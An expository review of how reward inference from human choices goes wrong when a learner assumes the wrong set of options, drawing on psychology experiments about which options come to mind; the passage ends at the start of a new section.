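# How the options people think of bias the values inferred from their behaviour

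## Inferring values from choices, and the options nobody sees

Reward inference means estimating what a person values from what they do. A computer program records a person's action and looks for a *reward function* (a numerical score over outcomes or actions that represents the person's values) under which that action would have been likely. Researchers call the recorded behaviour a *demonstration*, even when the person didn't intend to demonstrate anything. The best-known form of reward inference is inverse reinforcement learning, which reverses the ordinary process of starting from a reward function and finding behaviour that scores well on it.

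Researchers infer values from choices because reward functions are hard to write down. In chess, a win can count as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, but nobody has a comparable formula for scrambling an egg, an example that Rawat and Rust (2026) take from earlier work on training robots in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their survey also describes what they believe to be the largest published real-world application, in which Barnes and colleagues fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Economists have done much the same thing since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, and the two fields arrived at nearly the same mathematics. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that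 a similar idea lies behind the training that got large language models to follow instructions.

### The formula and its denominator

To get from an action back to a reward function, a learner needs some account of how values produce actions. The usual one is *Boltzmann-rational choice*, on which people pick better options more often, though not always. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use it to interpret many kinds of human behaviour, from demonstrations to switching a robot off. In slightly simplified form it reads:

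$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here $c$ is the option the person chose, $r$ is a candidate reward function, and $r(c)$ is the score that $r$ gives to that option. $C$ is the set of options from which the person was choosing, and $c'$ stands for each of its members in turn. The exponential turns scores into positive weights. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the scores govern the choice: at $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person almost always picks the best thing in $C$. (Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from a person who settles for something close to the best on average. The wider the margin that person tolerates, the lower the $\beta$.)

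The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the observed choice under that function, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

The sum in the denominator runs over every option in $C$, including those the person did not take, so the learner judges an action only relative to its alternatives. If $C$ has a single member, the fraction equals 1 for every reward function, and the choice gives the learner no information. If $C$ contains an alternative that some reward function rates much more highly than the chosen option, that reward function explains the choice poorly and becomes less plausible. When $\beta$ is very large, the learner effectively rules out any reward function that scores another member of $C$ above the chosen option.

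Somebody has to decide what goes into $C$. This is trivial when an experimenter shows a person two robot movements and asks which is better, because $C$ contains just those two movements. A demonstration comes with no such list, and the standard treatment is to let $C$ be every course of action the person could have demonstrated. Jeon and colleagues note that this is clever, since it draws on the person's own search through far more options than anyone could display, but that it "is also risky", since nobody observes the set and the learner may be wrong about what it contains.

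The *consideration set* contains the options the person thought about before choosing. The *assumed option set* contains the options the learner believes the person was choosing among. The learner's formula uses only the assumed option set, so the inferred values can be wrong when the two sets differ.

### Two packs of peanuts

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the problem with a supermarket that stocks two packs of peanuts, an expensive one in flashy packaging and a cheap, dull-looking one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that watches the purchase and assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

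A made-up example shows how the formula produces this. Suppose the robot starts with two equally plausible hypotheses. If the shopper cares about packaging, the flashy pack scores 2 and the dull one scores 0. If the shopper cares about value for money, the scores are reversed. Let $\beta$ be 1. With both packs in $C$, the probability of buying the flashy pack is about 0.88 under the packaging hypothesis and about 0.12 under the value-for-money hypothesis, so after one such purchase the robot is 88% confident that the shopper cares about packaging. With only the flashy pack in $C$, the probability is 1 under both hypotheses, so the robot correctly stays at 50% because the purchase doesn't help distinguish them.

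Repetition makes the problem worse. If the shopper overlooks the dull pack on three separate trips and the robot treats each trip as fresh evidence, its confidence passes 99%. The model's allowance for human error, $\beta$, doesn't correct this because it covers only random error, and a shopper who misses the same pack every week isn't behaving randomly. A learner that estimated $\beta$ from these perfectly consistent purchases would probably treat the consistency as a sign of a firm preference.

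Freedman and colleagues call a mismatch between the two sets *choice-set misspecification*. The mismatch is easy to detect if the shopper comes out with a third brand that isn't in the robot's set, because the robot has then observed a choice that its model rules out. It can respond by falling back on a cautious default. The robot gets no such warning in the peanut case, because the flashy pack belongs to both sets. In the researchers' simulations, the effect of a wrong set ranged from no harm on average to the robot learning the opposite of the truth.

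### From what is possible to what is chosen

"The options a person had" can mean several different things, and the peanut story works only because it is easy to slide from one to another. Four sets need separating:

- the options that are physically possible;
- the options that the person knows about;
- the options that came to mind on this occasion, which make up the consideration set;
- the option that the person chose.

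People have far more physically possible options than they could consider. *The Origins of Options* (Smaldino and Richerson, 2012) lists some things a person could do on entering a restaurant: smack the headwaiter, tap dance on a table, take a nap on the floor, try to walk through a wall, or turn round and leave. Almost nobody considers and rejects these, but a learner that assumes the diner chose from every possible action treats each one as something the diner rejected in favour of waiting for a table. This is harmless for the nap, which the diner really would have ranked low, but the inference goes wrong when the option the diner didn't think of is a good one.

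A person can know about an option without thinking of it. The shopper may have bought the dull peanuts last year and be able to describe the pack, but still not think of them in the aisle. *An Inattention Model for Traveler Behavior with e-Coupons* (2019) makes a similar distinction in consumer choice. It describes a three-stage process in which chance determines which options a person is aware of, and the person deliberately narrows these to a consideration set, then chooses from it.

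People can deliberately exclude options without considering each one. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) gives the example of a traveller who cuts five hundred hotels down to three by filtering for a rating of at least 7, three stars and a price between $150 and $200 a night. The traveller never thinks about the other 497 individually, but we can still infer something about their values from those exclusions because they chose the filter. We can't infer anything about their values from the absence of a hotel that was never on the website. What we can learn from an option's absence from the consideration set therefore depends on how it came to be left out.

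The same work describes a 1978 analysis by Hauser in which consideration sets explained nearly three-quarters of the variation in people's choices, while a model built on preferences alone explained about a quarter. Some of that gap must arise because knowing that a shopper has narrowed the choice to three brands makes the purchase much easier to predict, whatever the shopper likes. Consumer goods are also a special case, since they come from a fixed catalogue. Even so, a model of choice that ignores consideration sets leaves out a large share of what explains people's choices.

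The peanut shopper may have considered slightly more options than the story implies, since leaving without any peanuts probably came to mind. If so, the purchase shows that the shopper thought the peanuts were worth the price, but it still shows nothing about how the shopper valued the dull pack.

### What an option is, and what the definition leaves open

Psychologists call the step that fills the consideration set *option generation*. For a long time they paid it little attention, because in the standard experiment they give people the options. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, found researchers using "option" for everything from a chess move to the spin on a basketball. They proposed defining options as "representations of candidates for goal-directed action", and option generation as the forming of such representations.

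An option is a mental representation, so a possibility that nobody has thought of is not yet an option for anybody. It is a candidate, which distinguishes it from a daydream, and also from a plan, to which a person is already partly committed. The person needn't be conscious of treating it as a candidate. An option is also an action, so a goal such as being happy or getting an apology from the neighbour doesn't count.

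The four sets therefore do not nest inside one another. Kalis and colleagues imagine someone who thinks of going to see Rembrandt's *Night Watch* tomorrow, not knowing that the museum will be closed. The visit is impossible, but it still counts as an option, with a feasibility of zero. A learner that builds its assumed option set from an accurate model of the world can therefore err both by including options the person never thought of and by leaving out options the person wrongly thought possible.

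A person cannot choose a possibility they do not see as an option, so its probability of being chosen is zero, however good it is. Boltzmann-rational choice gives every member of $C$ a probability above zero. If the assumed option set includes such a possibility, the learner can explain why it is never chosen only by giving it a low reward.

In *Option generation in decision-making research*, a reply published two months later, Kolodny (2013) accepted the definition but objected that it specifies what option generation is, "but not how options are generated". Naming a process can make it seem explained. For instance, Kalis and colleagues had suggested that people who score high on the personality trait of openness to experience might see more options, and Kolodny replied that the trait is as poorly understood as the process it is supposed to explain. Kolodny called for models explicit enough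 to run on a computer and sketched one. In this model, the mind stores objects, actions and places as points in a network, with links for how strongly each calls up the next, and options arise as the person follows the links from wherever they are.

Kolodny also objected that Kalis and colleagues had left out fully automatic and habitual behaviour on the grounds that it involves no decision. Kolodny thought that this prejudged an open question, since the same mechanisms might produce both habits and decisions. The dispute matters somewhat for reward inference, because much of the behaviour a machine can record is habit. Smaldino and Richerson describe a regular at a favourite breakfast place who orders the usual without opening the menu, and so considers only one of the dozen dishes available.

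Kolodny's complaint is the more pressing of the two for a learner. The definition by Kalis and colleagues identifies the set of options that belongs in the denominator. But no definition gives the probability that a particular option gets into that set, which the learner also needs in order to calculate anything.

### Three errors that look similar

Gaps between what people do and what they value can also come from three other sources of error, which are easily confused with option generation.

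False beliefs are one reason a person's choices can misrepresent their values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers a person walking through a small grid of streets looking for a meal, who may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. This person thought of the noodle shop but was wrong about whether it was open.

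Weakness of will can also make choices a poor guide to values. In the same paper, a walker called Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by a route that passes a doughnut shop, and stops at the doughnut shop. She had both places in mind, but being near the doughnut shop made it briefly more attractive. From three episodes in which a person chose doughnuts twice and the café once, Evans and colleagues' model inferred a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Their model could infer this from differences between the routes, but an option that never came to mind leaves no such evidence.

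A person can also consider an option but overlook something about it. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulate drivers who pay attention to only some of the objects on the road. A driver with a strong bias to ignore ice steers straight over two icy patches. On each patch, the car has a 40% chance of sliding sideways, possibly into a parked car. The driver considered this route and chose it without taking the ice into account.

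This last distinction can be hard to draw. The peanut shopper missed a feature if they saw the dull pack but never read the weight on the label, and missed an option if they never saw the pack at all. The purchase and the robot's mistake are the same in both cases. However, better labelling would help the first shopper, while only pointing at the shelf would help the second.

### What would settle the matter

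People seem to handle this problem without much trouble when they watch others. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, describe two people sharing one burrito at a food truck. An onlooker would normally take them for a couple or close friends, but would be much less confident after learning that the truck was nearly out of food, because sharing may then have been the only way for both to eat. Chen and colleagues observe that participants in standard tests of such inferences don't have to find the alternatives themselves, because the experimenter supplies the possible actions or builds a grid world that fixes them. In their own model, a language model proposes the alternatives. But these are the options an onlooker would think of, which may not be the ones that occurred to the pair.

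The gap matters in practice if some options come to mind much more readily than others for reasons other than how good they are in the situation at hand. If every option had the same chance of coming to mind, people would still choose the better ones more often, and a learner with enough data would at least rank them correctly. We therefore need to know what governs which options people think of, how much this biases the values a learner infers, and whether the learner can correct for it. Rawat and Rust report "relatively little work" on inferring the rewards of people who fall short of full rationality, so the evidence has to come from several fields that seldom cite each other. Psychologists have asked people to report what occurs to them, made them judge quickly what is possible, and compared choices made from memory with choices made from a list. Computer scientists and economists have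 used simulations and proofs to work out what a learner with the wrong option set will conclude and which data could correct it.

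## Experiments that record what comes to mind

The most direct way to find out which options people think of is to give them an open question and then ask what occurred to them. Psychologists have done this with dinners, months of the year, zoo animals and an invented hobby. A learner needs these experiments to estimate the *generation probability*, $q$, the probability that a given option comes to mind in a given situation. The experiments suggest that $q$ depends less on how good an option is in that situation than on how good it has usually been, how common it is, and whether it has the features people use to sort things of that kind.

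### Cached values propose, planning chooses

*Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* (Morris, Phillips and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of estimating how good an action is. A *context-specific value* comes from thinking through what the action would lead to now. For example, someone with a vegetarian guest works out that steak would be a bad choice. A *cached value* is a stored estimate of how good the action has been on average, so steak keeps its high cached value whoever is coming to dinner. Looking up a cached value takes almost no effort, while working out a context-specific value takes time. Neuroscientists have usually treated the two as competing to control behaviour. Morris and colleagues propose that people use them together, with cached values bringing a few options to mind and context-specific values determining which one they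 choose.

In their simulation, an agent fills its consideration set $S$ with the $K$ actions that have the highest cached values $\hat V(a)$, then works out the value $V(a, x)$ of each one in the present situation $x$ and takes the best:

$$S = \{K \text{ actions with the highest } \hat V(a)\}, \qquad \text{choice} = \arg\max_{a \in S} V(a, x)$$

This is the strict version, in which $q$ is 1 for the top $K$ actions and 0 for all others. Morris and colleagues also describe a looser version, in which an action's chance of coming to mind rises with its cached value, and they don't commit to either version.

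The main example has 1,000 possible actions. Looking up cached values takes no time, working out one context-specific value takes 1 unit of time, carrying out an action takes 25 units, and the agent has 1,025 units in total. An agent that evaluates every action takes 1,000 units to do so and has time to act only once, but it picks the best action. A purely habitual agent relies on cached values alone and acts 41 times. An agent that evaluates only its five most promising actions takes 30 units to decide and act each time, so it acts 34 times.

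Which agent earns the most depends on how closely cached values correlate with context-specific ones. If the correlation is 0.5 and rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a rough calculation gives totals of about 3 for the exhaustive agent, about 66 for the habitual agent, and a little over 80 for the agent that considers five options. For correlations of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, Morris and colleagues found that the best consideration sets held between 2 and 12 of the 1,000 actions. At a correlation of 1, the habitual agent earns the most because the situation makes no difference.

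The advantage of evaluating only some options shrinks when there are few to choose from and acting takes a long time. With 20 options and a slow action, evaluating all of them does nearly as well. Morris and colleagues also left out once-in-a-lifetime decisions, such as where to go to college, because the effort of considering one more option is negligible compared with the stakes. A learner that assumes a person weighed every option may therefore make smaller errors about important choices among a few options than about everyday choices such as what to have for dinner.

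### Dinner after dental surgery

The simulation shows only that this would be a sensible way to decide. To find out whether people actually decide this way, Morris and colleagues ran nine studies, with 3,972 people after exclusions. Cached and context-specific values usually agree, so the researchers needed situations in which the two differ.

In the first study, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, seedy or chewy. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They then listed up to eight foods that had crossed their minds, including any they had rejected at once. Finally, they rated each food from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and again for how well it suited the situation.

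Of the foods that came to mind, 66% were above the midpoint for general liking and 13% were below it. For suitability, 49% were above the midpoint and 33% were below it, so a third of the foods were poor choices for someone with a sore mouth. In a regression with both ratings, general liking predicted whether a food came to mind with a standardised coefficient of 0.47, compared with 0.16 for suitability. (A coefficient of 0.47 means that when general liking rises by one standard deviation, the estimated chance that a food comes to mind rises by 0.47 standard deviations.) Suitability mattered more for the final choice. Of the foods people chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability and about 3% were below it, and general liking had no significant effect on which of the considered foods they picked.

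In a second study, ninety people planned a dinner for a friend on crutches with food restrictions similar to their own, knowing that they wouldn't eat any of it themselves. How much they generally liked a food still predicted whether they thought of it, with a coefficient of 0.57, compared with 0.17 for the food's suitability. A reward learner that assumed the cook had considered every dish would treat dishes that hadn't come to mind as ones the cook had judged wrong for the friend, when many would just be dishes the cook doesn't much like.

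A third study, with 105 people, also asked how often they ate each food, because people often eat what they like and the apparent effect of liking might be due to habit. General liking remained the strongest predictor of what came to mind, with a coefficient of 0.34, compared with 0.12 for frequency and 0.10 for suitability.

All these coefficients for what came to mind depend on a shaky step. The researchers have ratings for the foods people thought of and none for the foods they didn't, so they cannot directly compare the two. They use Bayes' rule instead:

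$$P(\text{considered} \mid g, s) = \frac{P(g, s \mid \text{considered})\; P(\text{considered})}{P(g, s)}$$

Here $g$ and $s$ record whether a food is above or below average in general value and in suitability, which makes four groups of foods. The denominator is the share of all the foods a person might have thought of that falls into each group. Nobody knows these shares, and Morris and colleagues assume they are equal. If people know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike, drawing dishes from memory at random would produce much the same result. The researchers reply that good things tend to be rarer than mediocre ones, which would make their estimate too low. They concede that food could be different, and it may well be, since people have little reason to learn recipes for food they don't enjoy.

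### Twelve months and their third letters

The months task avoids this problem, because everybody knows all twelve options and the experimenter controls how rewarding each one has been. A computer randomly assigned each month a value from 1 to 12 points. Participants then saw 132 pairs of months, chose one from each pair and collected its points. Next, they had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet, with a bigger bonus for a later letter. The instructions stressed that the old points were irrelevant. Finally, participants saw the months one at a time and marked whether each had come to mind.

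The table shows how a month's old points affected whether people reported thinking of that month in the four studies that used this design. The coefficients come from a different kind of regression from those in the dinner studies, so their sizes aren't comparable.

| Study by Morris and colleagues | People | Standardised coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 4 | 324 | 0.23 | 0.011 |
| Study 5 (pre-registered repeat) | 373 | 0.15 | 0.023, one-tailed |
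| Study 6 | 326 | 0.28 | 0.043 |
| Study 7, months that won points | about half of 1,787 | 0.15 | 0.004 |
| Study 7, months that lost points | about half of 1,787 | 0.03 | 0.63 |

The effect recurs whenever months win points, but it is small. By Study 4's estimate, if the 1-point month had a 30% chance of coming to mind, the 12-point month would have about a 38% chance. Among months in the consideration set, old points had no detectable influence on which one people chose. That choice depended almost entirely on the third letter. Study 6 also compared months of equal value that participants had chosen about 13 times during training with those they had chosen about 6 times. The months chosen more often were not significantly more likely to come to mind.

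The dinner studies find a large effect, but other explanations could account for part of it. The effect in the months studies is small but hard to explain in other ways. This difference in size isn't surprising, because a single session of collecting points is a poor substitute for decades of eating. The true influence of cached value on everyday choices could be anywhere between the small effect and the large one.

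Study 7 tested whether high-scoring months came to mind because they were good or because they were extreme. For half the participants, every month lost between 1 and 12 points. If extremeness explained the whole effect, these people should have thought most often of the months that lost the most, but they favoured neither those months nor the ones that lost the least. Morris and colleagues offer two explanations. People may tend to think of both good options and extreme ones, and these tendencies would cancel out among losses. Or cached values may guide option generation only when people learn them from gains, since the brain uses partly separate pathways to learn from rewards and from punishments. Either way, the evidence for the model comes from choices among good things, so applying it to somebody looking for the least unpleasant medical treatment would be risky.

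### Asking for the worst

In the last two studies, the most rewarding options were the wrong answers. Morris and colleagues asked 387 people either which meal they would most want someone to cook for them that evening or which they would least want. People asked for the meal they least wanted were over six times as likely to report thinking of one they liked as people asked for the meal they most wanted were to report thinking of one they disliked. Both groups were about equally good at picking the right meal from those they had thought of.

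This asymmetry is the researchers' main argument that cached value is more than an ordinary search filter. A car buyer can search above $20,000 as easily as below it, but people apparently can't reverse their tendency to think of good food. However, the question limited answers to normal meals that someone would reasonably cook, and people probably like most such meals. The final study avoided this problem by repeating the test with the months. The effect was strong in a first group of 135 people, but about a fifth as large and not statistically significant in a second group of 260. The combined result is significant, but Morris and colleagues call it preliminary.

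### Average, ideal and normal

A second line of research asks what comes to mind when people aren't trying to decide anything. It grew out of work on *normality*, people's sense of what is normal. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked one group of people for the average number of hours of television that a person watches in a day, another group for the ideal number and a third for a normal number. The answers averaged 4.0, 2.3 and 3.0 hours. For lies told in a week they were about 24, 3 and 8. Across 20 such quantities, both the average and the ideal helped to predict what people considered normal, and 14 of the 20 normal amounts fell between the two. (One exception was the doctor's waiting room, where people put the average delay at 18 minutes, the ideal at 4 and the normal at slightly over 18.)

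The word "normal" might just be ambiguous, so Bear and Knobe looked for the same mixture elsewhere and found it in judgements of what makes a good example of a category. People rated a sweet grandmother who tells stories and knits in front of her grandchildren as more typical than one who is occasionally grumpy and wants to be left alone, although they rated the grumpy one as more average.

They also tested whether people pick up such a mixture when learning about something new. Participants saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", each shown for one second with a grade for how well it worked. Some participants then adjusted a slider to make a normal stagnar, and both the average length and the best length influenced where they set it. Others made an average stagnar, and their settings did not shift towards the best length. The ideal therefore influenced people's sense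 of what is normal for some reason other than a mistake about the average.

Bear, Bensinger and colleagues (2018), in *What Comes to Mind?*, then asked whether the first thing people think of follows the same pattern. One group of 100 people gave averages or ideals for everyday quantities from a list of 40. Another 100 had about five seconds to type the first number that came to mind for phrases such as "number of hours of TV for a person to watch in a day". Averages predicted these first numbers more strongly than ideals did, with coefficients of 0.77 and 0.18, but adding the ideals improved the prediction by much more than chance would explain. Of the 40 first numbers, 26 fell between the average and the ideal, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

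### A product rather than a sum

The 40-quantity study doesn't show how frequency and goodness combine, which is the more important question for reward inference. If they add, an excellent but very unusual option could come to mind just because it is good. If they multiply, an option needs some of both to come to mind, so an excellent but very unusual one almost never does.

Bear and colleagues tested this with an invented hobby called "flubbing". Four hundred people saw how many minutes 100 flubbers had spent on the hobby in a week, with a health grade for each amount. More flubbing was healthier in half the conditions and more dangerous in the other half. Separately, the researchers varied whether the amounts formed one cluster around 45 minutes or two around 35 and 75. They then asked participants, without warning, for the first number of minutes that came to mind.

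They compared three accounts of how likely an amount $x$ is to come to mind:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Frequency only:}\quad & P(x) \propto F(x) + \epsilon \\
\text{Sum:}\quad & P(x) \propto w_1 F(x) + w_2 G(x) + \epsilon \\
\text{Product:}\quad & P(x) \propto F(x)\, G(x) + \epsilon
\end{aligned}
$$

$F(x)$ is how common the amount was, $G(x)$ is how good it was, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that gives every amount some chance. Goodness has to come from the health grades, and a B need not be exactly halfway between an A and a C in people's eyes. When more flubbing was healthier, the researchers therefore used

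$$G(x) = e^{\gamma (x - 80)} + b \quad \text{for } x < 80, \qquad G(x) = 1 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how steeply goodness falls away from the best grade and $b$ is the goodness that even a terrible amount retains. When flubbing was dangerous, they used the mirror image.

The product fitted best by a wide margin, even though the sum had two more adjustable parameters, and frequency alone fitted worst. The fitted values were $\gamma = 0.084$ and $b = 0.047$. With clusters of equal size at 35 and 75 minutes and a hobby that improves health, these values make 75 minutes roughly nine times as likely to come to mind as 35. The average answer rose from 34 minutes when flubbing was dangerous to 60 when it was healthy, while people's estimates of the average amount rose only from 41 to 49.

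Any extra information might have shifted the answers, so the researchers ran a control experiment with 101 people. They told some that long sessions were unhealthy and others that long sessions tended to happen at low altitude, which made no difference to anyone's enjoyment. The first numbers that came to mind averaged about 35 minutes in the health group and 41 in the altitude group. The difference is in the expected direction but only modestly significant ($p = 0.038$), so the evidence that goodness in particular has this effect is weaker than the main experiment suggests. Some participants may also have thought they were being asked for a sensible amount of flubbing, especially after reading 100 health grades.

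If the product rule holds for everyday options, people tend to overlook good options with low $F$, and a learner that assumes they considered everything will underestimate how much they value those options.

How much frequency matters is less clear. Bear and colleagues found that it dominates, whereas Morris and colleagues found only a weak effect for food and none for months. The results must differ partly because the questions did. Someone giving a number for daily calories has to start from a realistic figure, and someone choosing dinner has a goal that someone typing the first number that comes to mind lacks. Frequency also means something different in each case: how often other people do a thing, how often the participant eats a food, and how often the participant clicked on a month. A learner therefore can't take a single weight for frequency from these experiments and use it elsewhere.

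### Good options attract, but bad ones may not repel

*The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (Kominsky, Knobe and Bonawitz, 2025) reports two similar experiments with 397 children aged 4 to 9 and 189 adults in total. In the first, participants learned about an invented tool that worked better either when it was longer or when it was shorter. The researchers asked them to name the first length that came to mind and to predict the length of a tool picked at random.

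The tools' true average length was 40. In the study's *Supplementary tables*, adults' first-to-mind answers averaged 73 when longer tools were better and 22 when shorter ones were. Their predictions for a random tool averaged 44 and 38, close to the true average. This repeats the earlier finding with new materials and again suggests that adults know what is common even while they think of what is good. But the predictions of children aged 8 and 9 averaged 66 and 33, so what was good biased their expectations as well as their first thoughts.

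In the second experiment, some participants heard only about what made a tool better and others only about what made it worse. Information about what was better pulled first-to-mind answers towards the ideal at every age tested. Information about what was worse had no effect at any age, including on adults. This fits well with the losses condition in the months task, where value also stopped predicting what came to mind. The two experiments differ a good deal, but together they suggest that goodness draws options into the mind more reliably than badness keeps them out. (Immoral acts may be a special case, and psychologists have studied them mainly through quick judgements of what is possible.)

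### Lions, warthogs and murder

Most people asked to think of crimes probably come up with murder before jaywalking, although jaywalking is less bad. Mills and Phillips (2022), in *What comes to mind?*, use this example to argue that value only partly determines what people think of. They suggest that people store the members of a category by their features, such as how dangerous or large they are, and search mainly along the features that matter most for that category. For food, an important feature is how nice it is, which would make the results of Morris and colleagues a special case.

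The researchers tested this with seven categories, including zoo animals, jobs and vegetables. One group of people listed members of each category as they came to mind. A second group compared pairs of members, which produced a list of features, and a third group rated how well each feature described each member. The researchers could then calculate how well each feature predicted which members people thought of. Striking zoo animals came to mind more often and quiet ones less often. About 90% of participants thought of a lion and hardly anyone thought of a warthog, according to *Why Did That Come to Mind?* (2023), an article about the project in the science magazine Nautilus.

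To get an independent measure of how relevant each feature is, Mills and Phillips asked another 300 people to name as many category members with a given feature as they could in 30 seconds. They scored each feature by how many answers people gave and how fast. The features that scored highest tended to be the best predictors of what had come to mind. The correlation was 0.61 across all the categories, and ranged from 0.28 for jobs to 0.91 for chain restaurants.

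The two measures are not independent enough. If lions and tigers come to mind easily for a reason unrelated to danger, people will still list dangerous animals quickly, and "dangerous" will score as a relevant feature. The correlation could then arise because both measures reflect how easily people think of lions. Listing zoo animals is also very different from choosing what to do.

*Locating what comes to mind in empirically derived representational spaces* (Mills and Phillips, 2023) responds to the second worry with a decision task. According to Nautilus, people imagined taking children who were frightened of large animals to a zoo, with time to see only one animal. They still reported thinking of large, striking and dangerous animals first, then settled on something cute. As in the dental-surgery study, people thought of unsuitable options and then rejected them. Here, though, the options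 came to mind because they were striking, and how striking an animal is reflects much less of what people want than their general liking for a food does.

This makes it harder for the learner to infer a person's values. If cached value alone determined $q$, the options a person didn't think of would tend to be ones they had not much enjoyed in the past. But an option's absence may be unrelated to the person's values if $q$ also depends on how striking or large the option is.

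The wording of the question also matters, because people can search memory by some features and not by others. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is why suitability had any effect in the dental-surgery task, since somebody who needs soft food can think directly of soft food. People can't search memory for months with a late third letter, so in the months task they had to bring months to mind in some other way. Past problems also affect what comes to mind. *Seeking New Information With Old Questions*, a 2025 study of how children and adults think up questions, describes evidence that people reuse and recombine possibilities they have considered before.

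### First thoughts are alike

Real problems seldom come with a category such as food or zoo animals. In *The shape of option generation in open-ended decision problems*, Srinivasan, Acierno and Phillips (2022) gave 477 people a set of predicaments, such as a friend whose arm is stuck in a crevice on a remote hike or a partner who needs medicine the couple can't afford. Participants listed six or eight things they could do. The researchers used a language model to convert each answer into a string of numbers, which let them measure how far apart two answers were in meaning.

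Different people's first options were more alike than their later ones. In the two studies that collected ratings, people rated their earlier options as better or more rational than their later ones. There were exceptions. One participant's first idea for the trapped friend was to cut her arm off, and the fourth was to ask friends for help. The later options may partly reflect the instruction to keep going, since without it people would often have stopped after two or three.

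If nearly everyone thinks of the same few options, they also overlook the same ones, and collecting more data for reward inference will only strengthen the conclusion that people don't want the overlooked options. Pooling many people's choices would tend to even out the gaps if each person overlooked a random selection.

### Stopping at a good enough option

The models so far treat the consideration set as something people assemble before they start comparing. In practice, people often think of one option, judge it, and carry on only if it disappoints them. Nelle and Cushman (2022), in *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*, built a model of this process. Options come to mind in order of their approximate value, and evaluating each one has a cost $c$. In the simplest case, where only one option remains, the person evaluates it if

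$$E\big[\max(V_{\text{best}}, V_{\text{next}})\big] > V_{\text{best}} + c,$$

where $V_{\text{best}}$ is the value of the best option so far and $V_{\text{next}}$ is the still unknown value of the remaining one. Suppose that the best so far is worth 6, the next is equally likely to be worth 4 or 8, and thinking about it costs 0.5. The expected maximum is 7, which exceeds 6.5, so the person carries on. With a best option worth 7.5, the expected maximum is 7.75, which is less than 8, so the person stops.

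Such a person tends to stop just after finding something good, so the last option they consider should usually be better than those before it. If people instead decide in advance how many options to consider, and think of the most promising ones first, the last should usually be worse. Nelle and Cushman looked for this difference in data from 811 people who had done the months task and reported the order of their thoughts. People were more likely to stop at months whose third letter came later in the alphabet.

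However, the familiar order of the months considerably influenced what people thought of. January came to mind first for 31% of people, compared with the 8% expected by chance. Nelle and Cushman therefore repeated the test with 13 unrelated nouns that participants had just memorised, and got almost the same result. The rate of stopping rose by about 6% for each letter closer a word's third letter was to the target end of the alphabet, so it was nearly 80% higher when the third letter was ten letters closer.

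The finding also suggests another explanation for some older results. Other psychologists had observed that people who think of only one option tend to have a better one than people who think of several, and had taken this as support for a rule of going with one's first idea. Nelle and Cushman point out that the same pattern would appear if people stopped searching when their first idea was good and kept looking when it was poor.

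The consideration set therefore partly depends on the values the learner is trying to infer. A model that gives each option a separate $q$ would not capture this, because whether the third option comes to mind depends on how good the first two were. Even a consideration set with one member provides some information. If the person could have kept thinking but didn't, the learner can infer that the option seemed good enough that further search wasn't worth the effort.

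### What people can report about their own thoughts

Morris and colleagues checked their method in a pilot study in which 599 people had between 5 and 25 seconds to choose a dinner. People reported considering 3.7 foods on average, in line with earlier research. They reported more when they had more time, although an extra 20 seconds added less than one food. The researchers asked people to list the foods after they had chosen, because recording their thoughts while deciding might have changed the decision.

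Asking people afterwards relies on their memory, which may favour the options that the theory predicts. In the months task, a person who sees "August" on the screen and associates it with winning 12 points may easily believe that August came to mind earlier. This would create a link between points and reported consideration even if the points had never affected the search. Assigning points at random can't rule out this explanation for the link, though it rules out many others.

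Reports also don't reliably separate candidates from passing thoughts. Kalis and colleagues define an option as a candidate for action. Someone trying to name the worst possible dinner may think of lasagne only as a contrast, not as a possible answer, and would still list it. People can also leave out options they did consider, since they needn't be conscious of treating something as a candidate. If an option is missing from the list, the person may never have thought of it, rejected it too fast to notice, or forgotten it. A learner should therefore give more weight to a report that someone considered an option than to the option's absence from the list.

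An unusual option on the list may be especially informative. If people think of things that are common or good, an uncommon option probably came to mind because it was good. *Inverse option generation*, a preprint on how people interpret each other's suggestions, examines whether ordinary people reason this way when a friend brainstorms dinners for a vegetarian couple.

The hardest problem for a learner is that $q$ belongs to one person in one situation, while the experiments mostly measure groups. Each participant in the flubbing experiment gave a single number, so the product rule describes how a few hundred answers were spread across people. That spread could arise because each person's first thought varies from one occasion to the next, or equally because each person has one number that always comes first. If first thoughts vary, a learner that watched somebody for long enough would eventually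 see them consider the options they had missed. If they don't, the person would keep missing the same options, like the peanut shopper who overlooks the same pack every week.

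## Speeded judgements of what is possible

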